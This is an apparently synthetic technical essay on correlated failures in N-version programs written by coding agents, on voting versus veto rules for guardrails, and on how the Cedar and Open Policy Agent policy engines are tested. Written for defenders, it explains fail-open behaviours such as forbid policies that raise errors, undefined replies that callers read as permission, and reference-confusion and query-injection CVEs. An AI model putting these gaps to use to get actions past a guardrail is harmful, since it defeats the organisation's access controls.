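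In the middle row, the mean of d is 0.001 and its variance is 0.000099. Both versions fail together with probability 0.000001 + 0.000099 = 0.0001, a hundred times as often as independent versions would. Voting reduces failures by a factor of less than four, instead of more than 300. In the last row, voting increases failures because most versions are wrong about the hard inputs and outvote the few that are right. Adding more versions makes this worse, and with five, the majority fails on about 1,178 inputs.

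Eckhardt and Lee gave a more realistic example in which a single version fails twice in 10,000 inputs. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the uneven difficulty they assumed across inputs.

Uneven difficulty can also come from the logic of the task. Many of the launch conditions are true if *any* group of points has some property, so a mistake about one group doesn't show when another group makes the condition true. Suppose that no other group makes the condition true on a fraction m of inputs, and that two versions misjudge a group independently with probabilities a and b. Their visible failure rates are am and bm, but they visibly fail together at a rate of abm, which is 1/m times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent. Bishop calls this effect *error masking* and suggests that the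 launch problem may be close to a worst case.

The e-mail rule has the same form. A check that misreads one outside address still blocks the message if it recognises another. Two checks with different mistakes can therefore fail on the same small set of messages.

### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

The result changes if the versions come from deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty. For methods A and B,

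P(both fail) = E[d_A × d_B] = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose the hard 1% of inputs from the example above is split into two halves. Versions made with method A fail with probability 0.2 on inputs in the first half and never fail on the second, while versions made with method B never fail on the first half and fail with probability 0.2 on the second. Each version still fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, but an A version and a B version never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Two A versions would fail together on 200 inputs in a million.

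Bishop reports a real example from nuclear reactor protection software. For some faults, one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two could never both be wrong at once.

Such results are hard to plan for, because nobody knows in advance how difficult every input will be. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to assign methods for some systems in which one working version is enough. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

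In practice, it helps to look for differences that plausibly affect which inputs are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) mentions aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. Using different programming languages is a much weaker difference if both programmers will use the same formula.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

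Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, but coding agents have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave 23 models the original launch specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no hints about algorithms. The models ran in five agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations.

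As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 configurations, 12 never delivered the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. The 48 passing programs then ran on one million inputs. Of these, 27 had no failures, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115.36 expected under independence (z = 29.20). Using different programming languages did little to reduce coincident failures. There were 419 within each of the three languages, and 81 pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

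Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages combine the effects of one very unreliable program and of failures that many programs share. The worst program failed 10,469 times, which adds about 218 (10,469/48) to the single-program mean of 387 failures. Voting removes nearly all of these failures because the other two programs in a group usually outvote the worst one. Voting seems to help much less with shared failures. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. That pattern would make 5,406 groups fail, close to the 5,452 that the study found. If it holds, a random program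 has a 37.5% chance (18/48) of failing on each of those inputs, and a random group still has about a 31% chance.

Voting therefore protected well against a single bad program but poorly against a mistake that programs shared. Using only Codex would have worked at least as well here, since none of its 11 admitted programs failed on any input. But an organisation needs a trustworthy way to test the programs before it can make that choice.

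### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is only partly right, because their two main examples are quite different.

The most common mistake was in conditions 9 and 14, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains three points does not always pass through all of them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

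The specification clearly describes points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, and it doesn't require the circle to pass through them. The agents made a mathematical mistake about a hard part of the task. Condition 2 uses the same test but caused much less trouble. Error masking may explain this. Condition 2 usually applies to more groups of points, and if any one group really doesn't fit, a mistake about the others doesn't change the result.

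Conditions 3 and 10 did expose a real ambiguity. They compare an angle with a limit, and the specification allows programmers to measure the angle in either direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result when only six significant digits are kept. For example, angles of 0.012301 and 0.012302 radians both come to 6.27088 when measured the other way round. Some programs used one direction and the reference program used the other, so Ron and colleagues counted the resulting disagreements as failures. This affected far fewer programs than the circle mistake.

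Knight and Leveson likewise believed that none of the shared faults in 1986 came from the specification. But in other experiments the specification was the main cause. Bishop describes a project in which three teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection programs. With experienced programmers and good quality control, the only remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.

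Separate teams may even make such problems harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

An organisation that gives one policy to several agents should therefore expect shared mistakes even when the wording is precise. Better wording fixes ambiguities, but worked examples with answers are more useful for parts that are clear and still hard. None of the 200-case acceptance tests stopped the circle mistake, but one worked example with the three points above, used as a required test, would have.

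### Precise problems still produce shared failures

Results from a single specification may not generalize. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise description and one correct behaviour. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, given three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed basic tests and compared the failures of the rest.

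About two thirds of the pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The problems were precise, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain much of the overlap.

To measure what voting achieved, the researchers compared the actual gain with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

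effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one version)

A value of 1 would mean that voting delivered everything independence promises.

| Versions voting | Reliability | Effectiveness, all groups | Effectiveness, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

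Mixing models helped most. Mixing languages raised the effectiveness of three versions only from 0.37 to 0.44, and varying the prompts made hardly any difference. But no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, while one of the two reached 0.98 on its own.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore be less diverse than they look.

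The researchers deliberately left out problems that most programs solved or most failed, so 0.43 and 0.44 apply to tasks of medium difficulty. They also did not test the largest models of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are not necessarily more independent. In this study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but repeated attempts by the same strong model failed on the same inputs.

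### Voting or blocking on any objection

Suppose an organisation has three versions of a guardrail and runs all of them on every request. It can follow the majority, or it can block whenever any version objects. As with any checks in series, blocking on any objection allows only A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃, where each set holds the requests that one version allows. Majority voting allows

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₃) ∪ (A₂ ∩ A₃)

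This is a larger set, so majority voting blocks fewer harmless requests and lets more harmful ones through.

Suppose 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests arrive, and each version misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The table compares independent errors with partly shared ones. In the shared case, every version misses the same 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks the same 1% of harmless ones. The remaining errors are independent.

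| Rule | Missed harms, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed harms, partly shared | False alarms, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Majority of three | 28 | 118 | 58 | 1,030 |
| Two versions, either can block | 10 | 3,960 | 53 | 2,990 |
| Three versions, any can block | 1 | 5,881 | 50 | 3,970 |

With independent errors, majority voting improves on a single version in both respects, and letting any version block nearly eliminates missed harms. Shared errors remove much of this benefit. No rule can then get below 50 missed harms, because all three versions miss the same 50 harmful requests.

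Shared errors also make extra caution less effective. If errors are independent, replacing a majority vote with a veto for each version prevents 27 more harms, with about 210 extra false alarms per harm prevented. If errors are partly shared, it prevents only about 7 more, with about 390 extra false alarms per harm prevented. An organisation that assumed independence would badly overestimate the benefit of the veto.

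The choice still depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking on any objection makes sense for a large payment, which can wait for a person to approve it. The Gothenburg railway could use this rule because a red signal is safe. Bishop calls this arrangement a *fail-safe pair*, and in the table two versions that can each veto miss fewer harms than three that vote. For ordinary chat, where false alarms are frequent and a single miss does little damage, a majority vote is usually better. If stopping is dangerous, as when an agent is halfway through restoring a hospital's records, neither blocking nor allowing is automatically safe, and the organisation has to decide in advance what should happen.

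Before paying for three versions, the organisation should measure how often they fail together, using requests with known correct answers and many edge cases. It should also compare the group with its best single version. If the versions share mistakes, asking another agent for a fourth will probably help less than adding a check that works differently.

For the e-mail rule, three agents might all write a check that reads the "to" field and overlooks cc. A more useful second check would run at the mail server and read the list of addresses the server is about to deliver to. It might have other faults, but it would not miss cc recipients by forgetting that field. Littlewood and Miller's argument supports this kind of difference because it changes which messages are hard to check correctly.

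### One version on each path

Most organisations with several versions of a guardrail run each one on a separate path, so when one version gets a case wrong, the others cannot correct it.

Diversity then becomes a disadvantage for the organisation. If the three versions in the table guard three different paths, an agent whose request fails on one path can try the others.

| How the three versions' errors are related | Harmful requests, out of 1,000, that some path allows |
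|---|---|
| Identical | 100 |
| Partly shared, as above | 192 |
| Independent | 271 |

This ranking is the reverse of the one for voting. Independent errors are best when all the versions check the same request, but when each version guards a separate path, every new kind of mistake opens another gap. Three identical copies share one set of gaps, and one fix, copied to all three, closes a gap on every path.

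An organisation that has a different agent or team write the guardrail for each language therefore pays for N-version programming without getting its protection. To get that protection, it would have to send every request to several versions before acting, whichever path the request came by, which adds delay and means keeping every version running. If the delay and upkeep are too great, comparing the versions before release can still reveal faults, but the copies that guard separate paths should behave as nearly identically as possible.

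## Cedar: testing a policy engine against a proved model

Policy as code gives every service the same rule, but a mistake in the engine that evaluates the rule affects every service. To catch such mistakes, the developers of Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), maintain a second, much shorter program that defines what the engine should do. They have proved theorems about this program, and every night they compare its output with the engine's on random inputs.

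### Three policies and one decision

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a *principal* (a user or program) to perform an *action* on a *resource*. It can also refer to the *context*, which holds details of the request. The e-mail rule from the first section might become three policies.

```
// 1. An agent may send mail if every recipient is at example.com.
permit (principal in Group::"agents", action == Action::"send", resource)
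when { ["example.com"].containsAll(context.domains) };

// 2. The owner of a mailbox may write to anyone from it.
permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

// 3. Nobody may send a confidential message.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { context.confidential };
```

Before sending a message, the mail service requests a decision from Cedar's authorizer. The authorizer allows the request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and otherwise denies it. The table shows the results for an agent that does not own the mailbox, so policy 2 never applies.

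| Message | Policy 1 | Policy 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| to a colleague, not confidential | satisfied | not satisfied | allow |
| to an outsider, not confidential | not satisfied | not satisfied | deny |
| to a colleague, confidential | satisfied | satisfied | deny |
| to a colleague, no value for "confidential" | satisfied | error | allow |

### When a forbid raises an error

In the last row, policy 3 reads a value that the mail service did not supply, which is an error. Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error and decides using the others. The system therefore fails closed when the ignored policy is a permit, since this can only take permission away, but it fails open when the policy is a forbid, since a prohibited request can then get through.

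One argument for this design is that if every error led to a denial, one faulty policy could block unrelated requests. Cedar's security guide states that evaluating one policy cannot affect the evaluation of another.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) illustrates the danger with a forbid policy that should block connections to an administrators' endpoint unless they come through the administrators' network. The application sets a value to true for connections from that network and omits it for all others. The policy therefore raises an error for the connections it should block, and Cedar allows them. The response lists the error, but an application that reads only the decision will miss it.

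Cedar's main protection is its *validator*, which checks policies against a *schema* before anyone uses them. The schema lists the types of principal and resource, their attributes, the actions and the contents of the context. If the schema marks "confidential" as optional, the validator rejects policy 3 because the policy reads the value without first checking that it exists.

The validator also finds mistakes in parts of a policy that rarely run. One Cloud Please describes a policy that allows logins from the primary site or by an emergency account, with a misspelled attribute in the second condition. Cedar does not evaluate that condition when the first is true, so the policy works until somebody needs the emergency account.

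An author could repair policy 3 in either of these ways, and the validator would accept both.

```
// A missing value counts as "not confidential".
when { context has confidential && context.confidential }

// A missing value counts as "confidential".
unless { context has confidential && !context.confidential }
```

The "when" version removes the error but still allows the message in the last row of the table, because the validator cannot check whether the organisation wants that result.

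The validator's guarantee also covers only requests that match the schema. If the schema marks "confidential" as required and the mail service leaves it out, the error can still occur. Cedar can catch this by checking each request against the schema. One Cloud Please suggests that an application could also override an "allow" whenever the response lists an error. This seems a sensible default for a guardrail on dangerous actions, although a broken permit could then block requests that another permit allows.

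### A short model and a long engine

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called *verification-guided development*. The developers first model each main component in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and prove properties of the model. Separately, they write the production engine in Rust and test whether it behaves like the model. An earlier model, described in *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, was written in Dafny instead of Lean.

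In 2024, the Lean model had 1,673 lines, and the Rust code for the same components had about 11,600. The Rust code is longer partly because it contains optimisations and helpful error messages. The model leaves these out, so a person can read it as a specification. It also runs, so testers can check the Rust code's output against the model's.

The developers proved that a satisfied forbid policy always leads to a denial, that the authorizer never allows a request without a satisfied permit policy, and that the order of the policies does not affect the decision. These proofs are short because the model's authorizer is little more than the decision rule. They also proved that every function in the model finishes, and that Cedar can safely skip policies that cannot apply to a request.

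The hardest theorem is that if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy on data and requests that match the schema never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, its proof has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs. The theorems depend on Lean checking proofs correctly, but Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several other checkers that also accept the proofs.

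The engine itself has no such proof. Disselkoen and colleagues considered converting a Lean program to C and running that in production, but few developers know Lean, and the generated C would be hard to debug. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly but judged the available tools too limited. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates the enforcement code from the specification, so a proof covers the link between the two, which Cedar only tests. In exchange, its policy language can express less than Cedar's.

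### Generating tests that reach the rules

The Lean model is fast enough for differential testing, with a median time of 6 microseconds per decision against 10 for the Rust engine.

The hard part is generating useful inputs. If a generator creates policies, data and requests independently, a policy might read a mailbox's owner when the data contains no mailbox, or a mailbox with no owner. The policy then raises an error, and both programs ignore the policy and deny the request. They agree, but the test has exercised only their error handling. If random data supplied each attribute with a probability of one in ten, a condition that needed three attributes would be fully evaluated in only one test in a thousand.

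Cedar's main generator therefore builds each part from the one before.

```python
schema = random_schema()
data = random_data(schema)
policy = random_policy(schema, data)
request = random_request(schema, data)

assert rust_engine(policy, data, request) == lean_model(policy, data, request)
```

If the schema gives mailboxes an owner, the data contains mailboxes with owners, and the policy and the request refer to them. McKeeman's compiler tests needed valid programs for the same reason.

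But valid policies do not test the error handling, so the developers wrote a second generator whose conditions may contain type errors. They hoped it could replace the first, because their testing tool favours inputs that reach new code and might shift towards valid conditions by itself. This did not happen, so they kept both generators.

Even the main generator produced many wasted tests. In a typical run, 35.5% of its conditions were just "true" or "false". The developers reduced this to 9.7% by adding a generator of more varied expressions. A report of which lines had run would not have exposed the problem, because tests can run every line even when much of the testing time goes to errors.

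### What proof and testing found by 2024

Besides the four bugs found through proofs, random testing had found 21 by 2024.

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Writing a policy as text and parsing it gives back the same policy | 6 |
| The same, after the formatter has tidied the text | 2 |
| A policy that the Rust validator accepts causes no type error | 3 |
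| The parser copes with random bytes | 0 |

Only ten of the 21 came from comparing the engine with the model. Two of those were trivial, because the engine and the model used different names for the same functions. The other 11 came from *property-based testing*, which runs one program on random inputs and checks that it has some general property. This method needs no model, so a team with no experience of proofs could use it on a guardrail.

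Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed.

| Reason | Bugs missed |
|---|---|
| The generators did not systematically produce malformed policies or schemas | 3 |
| No test used the relevant part of the programming interface | 3 |
| The tests could have produced a suitable input but did not | 3 |

More testing time would not have helped with six of the nine, because the tests did not cover the relevant part of the program or type of input. The remaining three include the validator that ran forever, which the proof work caught, and an error in the operator "in", which policy 1 uses to decide whether the principal belongs to the group of agents.

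### One rule with two meanings

Some disagreements showed that the developers had not fully decided what a rule meant. An unreleased version of Cedar could measure the length of a text. There are at least three reasonable ways to do this, and the Rust engine and the Lean model did it differently.

| Text | Bytes (UTF-8) | Code points | Graphemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cafe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| café, with é as one code point | 5 | 4 | 4 |
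| café, with e and a separate accent | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A *code point* is a numbered item in the Unicode standard, and a *grapheme* is roughly what a reader sees as one character. A limit of four allows all three texts if it counts graphemes, two if it counts code points and one if it counts bytes. Two of an organisation's guardrails could easily differ in this way, because Python's ordinary length function counts code points and Rust's counts bytes. Cedar's developers eventually dropped the feature because they agreed it would confuse users more than it helped them.

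IP addresses caused several disagreements. Some programs treat a number with a leading zero as octal (base eight), so they read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1. Others ignore the zero and read it as 10.0.0.1, a private address. A policy that allows only private addresses could then approve 10.0.0.1 while the network software connects to 8.0.0.1. The Rust engine used an outside package that accepted octal numbers, but the Lean model rejected them. The developers later replaced the package with their own parser.

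In another case the error was in the model, which rejected "::", a valid way to write the all-zeros IPv6 address. The proofs didn't rule out this error because the theorems covered how Cedar reaches decisions, not how it should read an address.

### A hundred million tests a night

In 2024, the developers tested each target for six hours a day, generating millions of inputs for most targets. *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) reports nightly runs of about twelve hours. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million comparisons a night. The project releases a version only after the tests pass. According to Käldström, a new feature also stays experimental until it has a Lean model and both kinds of random test.

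This volume makes some bugs very unlikely to survive. If a bug shows up on a fraction q of the generated inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

One night of testing has about a 37% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in 100 million, but a month of nightly testing has almost no chance of missing it. A year of testing still has about a 96% chance of missing a bug that affects one input in a trillion. If the generator never produces an input that triggers the bug, q is zero and no number of tests will find it. The formula is only a rough guide, because Cedar's tool steers its inputs towards new code and so the tests are not independent.

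### Checking whether two sets of policies are equivalent

Random tests compare two engines. An organisation may also need to compare two sets of policies, for example when two services have different versions or somebody has rewritten a policy for clarity. Comparing their text is of little use, because it flags harmless changes and does not show what a small change does.

Cedar can answer this question for every possible request. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that its designers limited it so that a program could translate any policy into logic precisely. For policy sets A and B, the translated question is whether there is a request r and a collection of data s such that

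A allows r given s, and B denies r given s

An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, searches for a request that A allows and B denies. If it proves that none exists, B allows everything that A allows. If A also allows everything that B allows, the two sets are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a *counterexample*, a specific request on which they differ.

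Comparing the two repairs of policy 3, for example, the solver would find a message to a colleague with no value for "confidential", which the "when" version allows and the "unless" version denies. It would find no request that the "unless" version allows and the "when" version denies, which proves that the "unless" version is stricter.

AWS released tools for this in June 2025 (*Introducing Cedar Analysis*). They rely on a correct translation, because a mistake in it could make the solver report that two different policy sets are equivalent. Torlak's *SymCert* (2026) warns that such mistakes are subtle and hard to catch through testing alone, and presents a translator proved correct in Lean. This proof fills a gap in the original work, because Disselkoen and colleagues were still writing the Lean model of the translator in 2024. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses the solver to guide an AI agent that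 writes policies.

An equivalence check covers only the policies, so two services with equivalent policies can still behave differently if their engines do.

### A second engine in Go

Cedar has a second engine, cedar-go, written in the Go language by StrongDM, a company that sells access control software. StrongDM already had its own authorization rules as Go objects, and it says it did not want to turn them into Cedar text only for a parser to turn them back into objects. It also preferred a library in the language its developers used. AWS accepted cedar-go into the official Cedar project.

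cedar-go evaluates policies but lacks several other parts of the Rust version. In April 2026, Cedar's description of the library listed the formatter, policy templates and the command-line tools as missing, and the validator as experimental. The missing validator matters most, given what happens when a forbid raises an error. Since validation depends on the policy and the schema, an organisation can run the Rust validator once and then distribute the accepted policies to its Go services.

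The Go developers use a shared conformance suite, which the Cedar project builds from its random tests, instead of running the Lean model on each new input. According to Cedar's guide to the suite, the testing tool runs for six hours and keeps each input that reaches code no earlier input had reached. Another tool then shrinks the collection. Each test records the expected decision, the policies that led to it and the policies that raised errors. The list of errors is useful because two engines may both deny a request when only one has evaluated the policy properly.

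StrongDM runs the suite on every proposed change. Käldström says the suite, with its millions of cases, made it feasible to write the Go engine. The suite is probably the most useful part of Cedar's approach for an organisation that implements one guardrail in several languages, because only one team has to maintain the model and generators, and every other team gets the expected results in a file.

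The suite missed a flaw in cedar-go that the security company Aikido (2026) reported in April 2026. If a JSON record contained text values named "type" and "id", the library treated the whole record as a reference to a principal or resource and dropped its other fields. A forbid policy that needed one of those fields would then raise an error, and Cedar would ignore it. The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 1.5.2, including some that had passed the shared suite. A random generator may seldom give one record both of those names, although they are common in real data.

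A separate engine can also implement features before the model covers them. According to the change log in Cedar (2025), cedar-go added types for dates and durations after the language had accepted them but before anyone had formally analysed them.

Keeping the two validators aligned has taken a lot of work. In *Add corpus coverage cases and validation updates*, Hassey (2026) proposed changes on 18 March 2026 that would have made the Go validator handle "if" expressions, "or", equality and several other features more like the Rust validator does. The reviewer did not fully understand many of the changes and asked why Codex had made one of them, but expressed "faith in the test methodology". Hassey closed the proposal the same day without merging it, and no one in the discussion named a replacement. The Go validator was still experimental in April 2026.

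The reviewer's position will probably become common as agents write more code. Trusting the tests is reasonable if they cover the behaviour that changed, but the JSON flaw shows that a suite with millions of cases can still have a gap.

### Calling the Rust engine from other languages

A *language binding* lets a program in one language call a library written in another, so developers don't need to write a second engine. CedarJava lets Java programs call the Rust engine, and a package in Cedar's main repository does the same for JavaScript. There is also an unofficial Go binding on pkg.go.dev, Go's package site. Programs that use these bindings all run the engine that Cedar's developers compare with the Lean model, so they should evaluate a given policy on given data the same way if they use the same version of the engine.

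The data still has to cross from one language to the other, and CedarJava sends it as JSON, in which certain reserved names mark a reference to a principal or resource. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-55772* explains that CedarJava did not stop an ordinary record from using those names. If an application copied user-supplied names, such as the labels on a file, into a record, the user could make the engine treat the record as a reference, and a policy that relied on it could give the wrong answer. The developers fixed this in versions 2.3.6, 3.4.1 and 4.9.0, and GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), appeared in June. A second GitLab advisory, *CVE-2026-55771* (2026), followed in July and concerned incorrect equality comparisons in CedarJava.

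The Java and Go flaws are almost the same mistake. In each, one component wrote a record and another read it as a reference, which changed the input to Cedar rather than the meaning of its policies. Neither the proofs nor the nightly comparison could have found this, because both start from data that is already inside Cedar.

A binding still seems the better default for an organisation that wants every service to make the same decisions. With a binding, only the data conversion needs testing, whereas a separate engine could behave differently anywhere. The conversion is also fairly easy to test by generating records in Java, including some with reserved names, and checking that the Rust side receives them unchanged. A separate engine makes sense when a service cannot include compiled Rust code, or when the rules already exist as objects in the other language, as at StrongDM.

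### Mistakes outside the model

Cedar's parser has no Lean model, partly because the developers were not sure what they could usefully prove about one. Property-based tests cover part of this gap, but three of the nine bugs missed by 2024 involved malformed policies or schemas.

Much also depends on the data the application gives Cedar. In the e-mail example, the mail service has to compile the list of recipients' domains. If it reads only the "to" field, policy 1 allows a message with an outsider in cc, even though Cedar evaluates the policy correctly. Policy 1 also allows the message if a fault in the service produces an empty list, because the condition that every domain is example.com holds for an empty list. Cedar's security guide tells developers to normalise data before they call the engine, since Cedar treats Example.com and example.com as different strings.

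One Cloud Please describes a subtler case, in which a policy lets people redeem any ticket marked "active". The application lets the caller supply the resource's full identifier, including its type. Alice's ticket is inactive, but her user account is marked "active", so she can submit her account as the ticket and Cedar allows it. The policy could prevent this by requiring the resource to be a ticket.

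Finally, the policy itself can be wrong. One Cloud Please gives this condition for a document that only its owner may open, and only if it is unrestricted.

```
if resource.owner == principal then true else false && resource.isRestricted == false
```

Cedar treats everything after "else" as part of the "else" branch, so an owner can open the document even when it is restricted. The condition has no type errors, so the validator accepts it, and the Rust engine and the Lean model both allow the request. Putting parentheses around the "if" expression fixes the policy.

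The solver can catch some of these mistakes if the organisation states its most important limits separately. For the e-mail example, somebody could write a second set of policies that allows everything except confidential messages and agents' messages to outsiders from mailboxes they do not own. The solver can then check that the real policies never allow more than this set. The limits have to come from the organisation's written rule, and preferably be written by someone who did not write the existing policies, because limits copied from those policies would repeat their mistakes.

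## Open Policy Agent: one policy file run by several engines

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that organisations run beside their services, gateways and clusters. Its policies are files written in the Rego language, and at least four engines can run them. OPA has no formally verified model like Cedar's, so the engines' developers rely on a shared set of test cases to keep the engines consistent.

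### When a rule has no value

The e-mail rule looks like this in Rego.

```rego
package mail

allow if {
    count(input.domains) > 0
    every domain in input.domains {
        domain in data.company.domains
    }
}
```

The caller sends the *input*, here the domains of a message's recipients. The operator loads the *data*, here the list of the company's own domains. The first condition stops an empty list from passing, which was a gap in the Cedar version.

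```json
{"input": {"domains": ["example.com"]}}
```

```json
{"company": {"domains": ["example.com", "example.org"]}}
```

OPA allows this message. For a message to outside.test, "allow" is *undefined* rather than false, because no line in the file ever makes it false. In Rego, undefined means that it has no value.

| Domains in the input | Value of "allow" | OPA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | true | `{"result": true}` |
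| outside.test | undefined | `{}` |
| field missing | undefined | `{}` |

According to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*, the reply has the HTTP status 200 ("OK") in all three cases, so the outcome depends on how the caller interprets an empty reply.

```python
# Caller A
if reply.get("result") is True:
    send(message)

# Caller B
if reply.get("result") is not False:
    send(message)
```

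Caller A enforces the policy, but Caller B sends every message because OPA never replies "false". Nobody could find this mistake by reviewing the policy file, which is correct and identical for both callers.

Open Policy Agent's documentation recommends the line `default allow := false` for policies that deny by default. The line makes OPA reply "false" whenever no rule allows the message. Caller B then works too, but only while it asks for the right rule. If its developer misspells the rule's name in the address, or the instance has not loaded the policy yet, OPA again returns 200 and an empty reply. The default in the file and a strict test for "true" in every caller are therefore both worth having.

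Callers also make mistakes with the input, which must go under the name "input" in the request. In *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body*, anderseknert (2022) describes new users who leave that name out and get an empty response. OPA now treats any other top-level names in the request as metadata, so the domains still don't reach the policy.

Other interfaces handle an undefined result differently. OPA's older webhook address returns a 404 error. The APISIX gateway treats a reply without a result as malformed and logs an error, as Robinyo reported in June 2025. In Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, the engine counts an undefined final result as false, according to HashiCorp's *Language*, although the application can still find out that the value was undefined. Sentinel's approach seems safer for a guardrail because developers don't have to decide how each caller should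 handle an undefined result.

OPA's data filters are probably the most dangerous case. OPA can turn a policy into a condition for a database query, so that a user sees only the permitted rows. A reply with no "query" field means the user is allowed to see no rows, while an empty string in that field means the user is allowed to see all of them. A Python developer who writes `result.get("query", "")`, a common way to avoid an error on a missing field, therefore turns a denial into permission to see every row.

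A published vulnerability, CVE-2025-46569, also involved the call to OPA. A crafted request address could insert Rego code into the query that OPA built from it, which in some circumstances could produce a wrong decision. An application that put a user's text into the address was at risk even if its policy was sound. OPA's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.4.0.

### Rules that refuse

As with errors in Cedar, an undefined value is mostly harmless in a rule that allows requests, but it prevents a rule that refuses requests from taking effect.

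```rego
deny if input.classification != "public"

deny if not endswith(lower(input.to), "@example.com")
```

If the classification is missing, the first rule does not apply, because a comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined. According to Open Policy Agent's language guide, this includes "not equal" comparisons.

The second rule does not refuse a message with no "to" field, though someone reading it would expect it to. OPA breaks the line into steps and runs `lower(input.to)` before the "not". When the field is missing, that step has no value, so the whole rule fails. A plain `not input.approved` succeeds when its field is missing, so an author who has tested the simple form may well trust the longer one.

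Open Policy Agent (OPA) 1.17.0 added a fix, which the release notes recommend for every policy that uses "not". With the line `import future.keywords.not`, OPA puts all the steps inside the negation, and the refusal applies. Policies without the import keep the old behaviour. This avoids changing existing policies without warning, but two files with identical rules can now behave differently if only one has the import.

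### Four ways to run Rego

The original engine is written in Go and can run as a server or as a library inside a Go program. The library avoids a network call, but updating it requires rebuilding the program.

OPA can also compile a policy to WebAssembly, a portable binary format that browsers and many other programs can run. Open Policy Agent's *What is WebAssembly (Wasm)?* explains that the compiled module contains the policy, not a copy of the OPA server. The module supports the whole core language but not all the *built-in functions*, the ready-made operations that a policy can call. The host, the program that loads the module, has to supply the others. SUSE's *Builtin support* describes this division for one host, a controller that checks changes to Kubernetes clusters.

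Regorus is Microsoft's independent engine in Rust, and programs in C, Java, Python and several other languages can call it. Microsoft also has a C++ engine, rego-cpp, which Rust programs can use through the regorust package.

All these engines can use OPA's compliance cases. Each case contains a policy, any data and input it needs, a query and the expected result. OPA's own tests run the cases through the Go engine and through compiled WebAssembly modules.

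| Engine | Built-in functions missing or left to the host | Agreement with OPA |
|---|---|---|
| Go server or library | none | the reference for the others |
| WebAssembly | `http.send` and others | core language in full; functions from the host need separate tests |
| Regorus | cryptographic functions, by design; some for login tokens, network ranges and other tasks | passes the cases for OPA 1.2.0, except for 24 groups affected by missing functions |
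| rego-cpp | `http.send`, GraphQL, network and JSON schema functions, among others | supports the language as of OPA 1.18.1 |

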